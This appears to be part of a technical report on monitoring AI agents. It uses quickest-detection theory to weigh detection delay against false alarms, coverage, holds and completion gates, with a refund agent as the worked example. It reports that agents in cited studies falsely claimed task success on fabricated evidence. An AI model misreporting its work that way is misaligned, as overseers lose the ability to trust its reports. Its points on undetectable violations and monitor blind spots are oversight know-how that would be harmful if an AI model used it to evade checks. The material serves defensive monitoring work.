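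*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that simple rules of this kind are nearly the best possible. It judged a rule by its average delay for the worst possible starting moment and the worst possible history before it (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). Among rules that average at least γ between false alarms, the shortest possible delay is about ln γ / D, with a relative error that shrinks to zero as γ grows, and CUSUM reaches that limit.

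The next table assumes that each step carries 1 nat and that the detector eventually finds every error. The coverage figures also assume a fixed delay, which is the least favorable case when the damage hazard is constant.

| Mean steps between false alarms | Mean delay | c, mean damage time 5 steps | c, mean damage time 100 steps | Error-free 100-step runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
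| 100 | 4.6 steps | 0.40 | 0.95 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 steps | 0.25 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 steps | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1% |

Loosening the threshold to halve the detection delay, from 9.2 to 4.6 steps, produces a hundred times as many false alarms. The earlier alarms gain almost nothing when damage is slow, so the strict threshold is clearly better in that case. When damage is fast, they more than double coverage but interrupt most good runs. Doubling the information per step would also halve the delay, without adding false alarms, so giving a monitor the task's requirements may help more than any change to its threshold.

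Looking more often also shortens the delay, if each look brings new evidence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies Lorden's result to the monitoring of AI agents and concludes that halving the interval between looks halves the delay. At the same threshold, however, twice as many looks also produce twice as many false alarms per hour. Raising the threshold enough to undo that increase adds about 0.7 looks to the delay if each look provides 1 nat of evidence. Checking an agent twice in one step would not help, because both looks would be at the same record. The paper also covers violations that leave no trace in what the monitor observes. Their D is zero and their delay is infinite, so they cannot be detected at any threshold. In the race model, they are the errors that lower p.

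Minimizing mean delay is still not quite the right goal. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) notes that the usual criteria may be unsuitable when delaying detection past a certain window does too much harm, and instead aims to detect intermittent changes reliably. Effective coverage likewise measures how reliably errors are detected within a window, which varies from error to error.

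### How far real detectors are from the limit

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured this trade-off for hallucinations, passages in which a language model makes things up. Itkin estimated D at about 3.5 nats, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), Lorden's limit on the detection delay was 1.3 tokens.

The five working detectors were much slower, and at this setting they caught only 21 to 40 percent of the onsets. The fastest, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier tokens, took 11.5 tokens on average to flag the onsets it caught. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the network's score, which used only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats of information per token. Recalibrating the network's confidence could not recover the rest, and adding input features did not help.

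Two of Itkin's detectors present the same choice as A and B. The fast network caught 24 percent of onsets in 11.5 tokens, while a classifier that scored each token separately caught 40 percent in 17.9 tokens. The classifier caught 1.7 times as many onsets and took 1.6 times as long, so under constant hazards it is the better choice at every damage time. With one false alarm per 200 tokens, the network caught 32 percent in 13.3 tokens and the classifier caught 33 percent in 21.4, so the network is the better choice unless damage is very slow. Changing the false-alarm budget can therefore reverse the choice, so a fair comparison has to use the same budget for both detectors.

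Itkin also points out that a false-alarm rate per token is not the same as a rate per text. A text of about 120 tokens gives a detector about 120 chances to raise a false alarm, so a 1 percent rate per text requires a rate near 0.01 percent per token. For an agent, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step would interrupt 63 percent of error-free runs of 100 steps.

### The cost of stopping good runs

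In an example with 1,000 runs, 100 contain one error each, and the mean damage time is 5 steps. B prevents 25 more damaging errors than A (58 against 33), but it may also stop more of the 900 good runs by mistake. If a wrongly stopped run is as bad as a damaged one, B is the better choice only if it stops fewer than 25 more good runs (2.8 percent of them) than A. If damage is ten times as bad, the limit rises to 28 percent. In runs of 100 steps, these limits correspond to about one extra false alarm per 3,500 steps and one per 300 steps.

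In tests by Shen and colleagues, the judge that caught more failures also flagged many more successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol found a mistake in 46 of 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of 10 successful ones. OpenAI o3, an older model, found one in 34 of the failed runs and 3 of the successful ones. The agent they judged succeeded in 68 percent of its runs. At that rate, stopping every run that GPT-6.1 Sol flagged would end 31 of the 32 failing runs and 54 of the 68 successful ones in every 100. Using o3 instead would end 23 failing runs and 20 successful ones. GPT-6.1 Sol would therefore stop 8 more failing runs but also 34 more successful ones, so it is the better choice only if stopping one more failing run is worth losing more than four successful ones. Ten successful runs are a very small sample. Some of the flagged mistakes may also have been real ones that the agent later repaired, but stopping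 those runs would still have lost successful results.

A flag that comes too late to save the task can still save money, but c does not count that saving. In *Failure as a Process*, only 18 percent of failed runs ended soon after the point of no return. Two studies have measured the saving. *BAGEN* (2026) had the agent's model estimate at each turn whether it could still finish within its budget, and stopped the run if it could not. This saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Savings were largest with GPT-5.2, which also had the highest rate of wrongly stopped runs, 6.6 percent.

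*Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a method that predicts failure within the first few rounds from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The method saved up to 60 percent of computing while keeping 90 percent of the runs that would have succeeded. For an agent that succeeds 68 percent of the time, losing the other 10 percent of those runs would lower its success rate by nearly 7 percentage points, which is a large loss unless computing is the main expense.

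The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Ending the run loses all its work, whereas pausing it for an automatic second check loses only a few seconds. A team can therefore set a low threshold for pausing the run and a high one for ending it.

### Running both detectors

A team that runs both detectors gets the earlier of the two flags. If A and B respond to an error independently and the mean damage time is 5 steps, the calculation has three parts.

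| Errors that can be found by | Share of all errors | Combined detection hazard | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.693 | 1.1 | 0.586 |
| A only | 0.297 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| B only | 0.007 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| Total | 0.997 | | 0.69 |

Together, detectors A and B catch 0.69 of errors in time, compared with 0.58 for B alone. If B catches in time every error that A does, the pair does no better than B. If they never catch the same error in time, the pair catches 0.91. With a mean damage time of 100 steps instead, the pair catches 0.96. Their false alarms also add up.

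Real detectors seem to fall between these extremes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared a small classifier that takes about a millisecond with a language model that takes about four seconds. Both looked for runs in which an agent claims success but has failed. Their scores correlated at 0.41, and each found some cases that the other missed. When the detector flagged a tenth of all runs, half of its flags were false.

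If delay is measured in the agent's steps, the point at which someone runs a detector often matters more than how long it takes to compute. The classifier takes milliseconds and the judge takes four seconds, but neither can detect a false claim of success until the agent has made it, which may be many steps after the original error. The judge would also have kept pace with the agent that renamed its account, which took about 13 seconds per action.

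Partnership on AI recommends placing controls before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, which limits how many detectors a team can add.

### Slowing the damage

Besides speeding up or widening detection, a team can give its detectors more time by delaying the damage. Since c depends only on the ratio of δ to η, halving the damage hazard raises c as much as doubling the detection hazard. With a mean damage time of 5 steps, A catches 0.33 of errors. That rises to 0.50 if the team either halves A's mean delay to 5 steps or doubles the mean damage time to 10. Even when the hazards aren't constant, doubling every damage time has the same effect on c as halving every delay, because detection comes before damage in the same cases either way.

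The simplest way to gain time is to hold an action's effect, such as an outgoing email, for a fixed number of steps while the agent carries on. If the hold lasts h steps, then

c = p × (1 − e^(−δh) × η/(δ + η)).

| Length of hold (mean damage time 5 steps) | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 steps | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 10 steps | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 20 steps | 0.90 | 0.70 |

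With a hold of more than about 8 steps, A becomes the better detector. B gains little because it was already fast, and extra time doesn't help it find errors it can't recognise. A team that can delay its agent's effects should therefore choose the more complete detector. At 13 seconds per step, a ten-step hold delays an email by about two minutes, which most customers would not notice. But the hold also delays every correct email, and some actions can't wait because the agent needs their result for its next step.

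An undo window, such as Railway's 48 hours for a deleted database, does the same job after the action. Staging reduces the size of the harm. Suppose an agent has 500 refund emails to send and the same mistake affects them all. If it sends ten first and the rest an hour later, detecting the mistake within that hour limits the harm to ten wrong promises. That error still counts as lost in the coverage figure, so a team that stages its actions should also record how much harm each error did.

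A gate goes further and holds an action until a check has passed. A gate is worthwhile when an agent declares its task complete, since 26 percent of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process* claimed success on fabricated evidence. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a gate that accepts this declaration only if evidence from the run supports it. The study planted faults in saved states of runs and compared several methods of judging whether the task was complete.

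| Method | Faulty states accepted as complete (of 288) | Clean states held back (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic critic | 252 | 0 |
| Critic that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| Gate that checks the evidence | 0 | 0 |

The full-record critic is much more complete than the basic one, but it holds back half of the clean states. The gate probably got a perfect score partly because the researchers planted the kinds of fault that it checks for. When they removed the check that the evidence covers every claim, the gate accepted 36 faulty states. The test had only 36 clean states, so the gate's true rate of false holds could be as high as 8 percent.

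### A decision procedure

The order of these steps matters because the early ones can make the later ones unnecessary. The example is the refund agent, with its made-up damage hazard.

1. **List the routes by which the agent can do damage, and how long someone can undo each one.** Where an action does its damage at once, only a check before the action counts. Choose the most complete check available there, since the action waits for it. The refund agent's spreadsheet edits are easy to undo, but its emails are not.
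2. **Measure the response delay.** If it is longer than the typical damage time, let the detector pause the agent, or hold the effect, before paying for a faster detector.
3. **Run the candidate detectors silently on the same errors, at the same rate of false alarms.** About 100 errors, planted or replayed, are enough to find large differences. Record when each detector flags each error, and when the error does damage.
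4. **Compare the detection curves.** If one is higher at every time, choose that detector. If they cross, average each curve over the damage times, counting only errors that would have done damage and that the agent would not have repaired. The break-even formula is a rough substitute when the damage times are only guesses.
5. **Charge each detector for its false alarms.** Multiply the extra good runs it stops by the cost of a stop, and compare that with the extra damage it prevents. If a fast detector fails this test, let it trigger a cheaper response.
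6. **Recalculate with a hold, an undo window or both detectors together.** If the refund errors that have done no damage by step 5 never do any, B catches 68 in 100 in time and A catches 43. With emails held for ten steps, A catches 78 and B catches 70.
7. **Improve whichever of p and s is smaller, and repeat the measurements when the agent's model changes.** A detector's benefit may not carry over to the next model.
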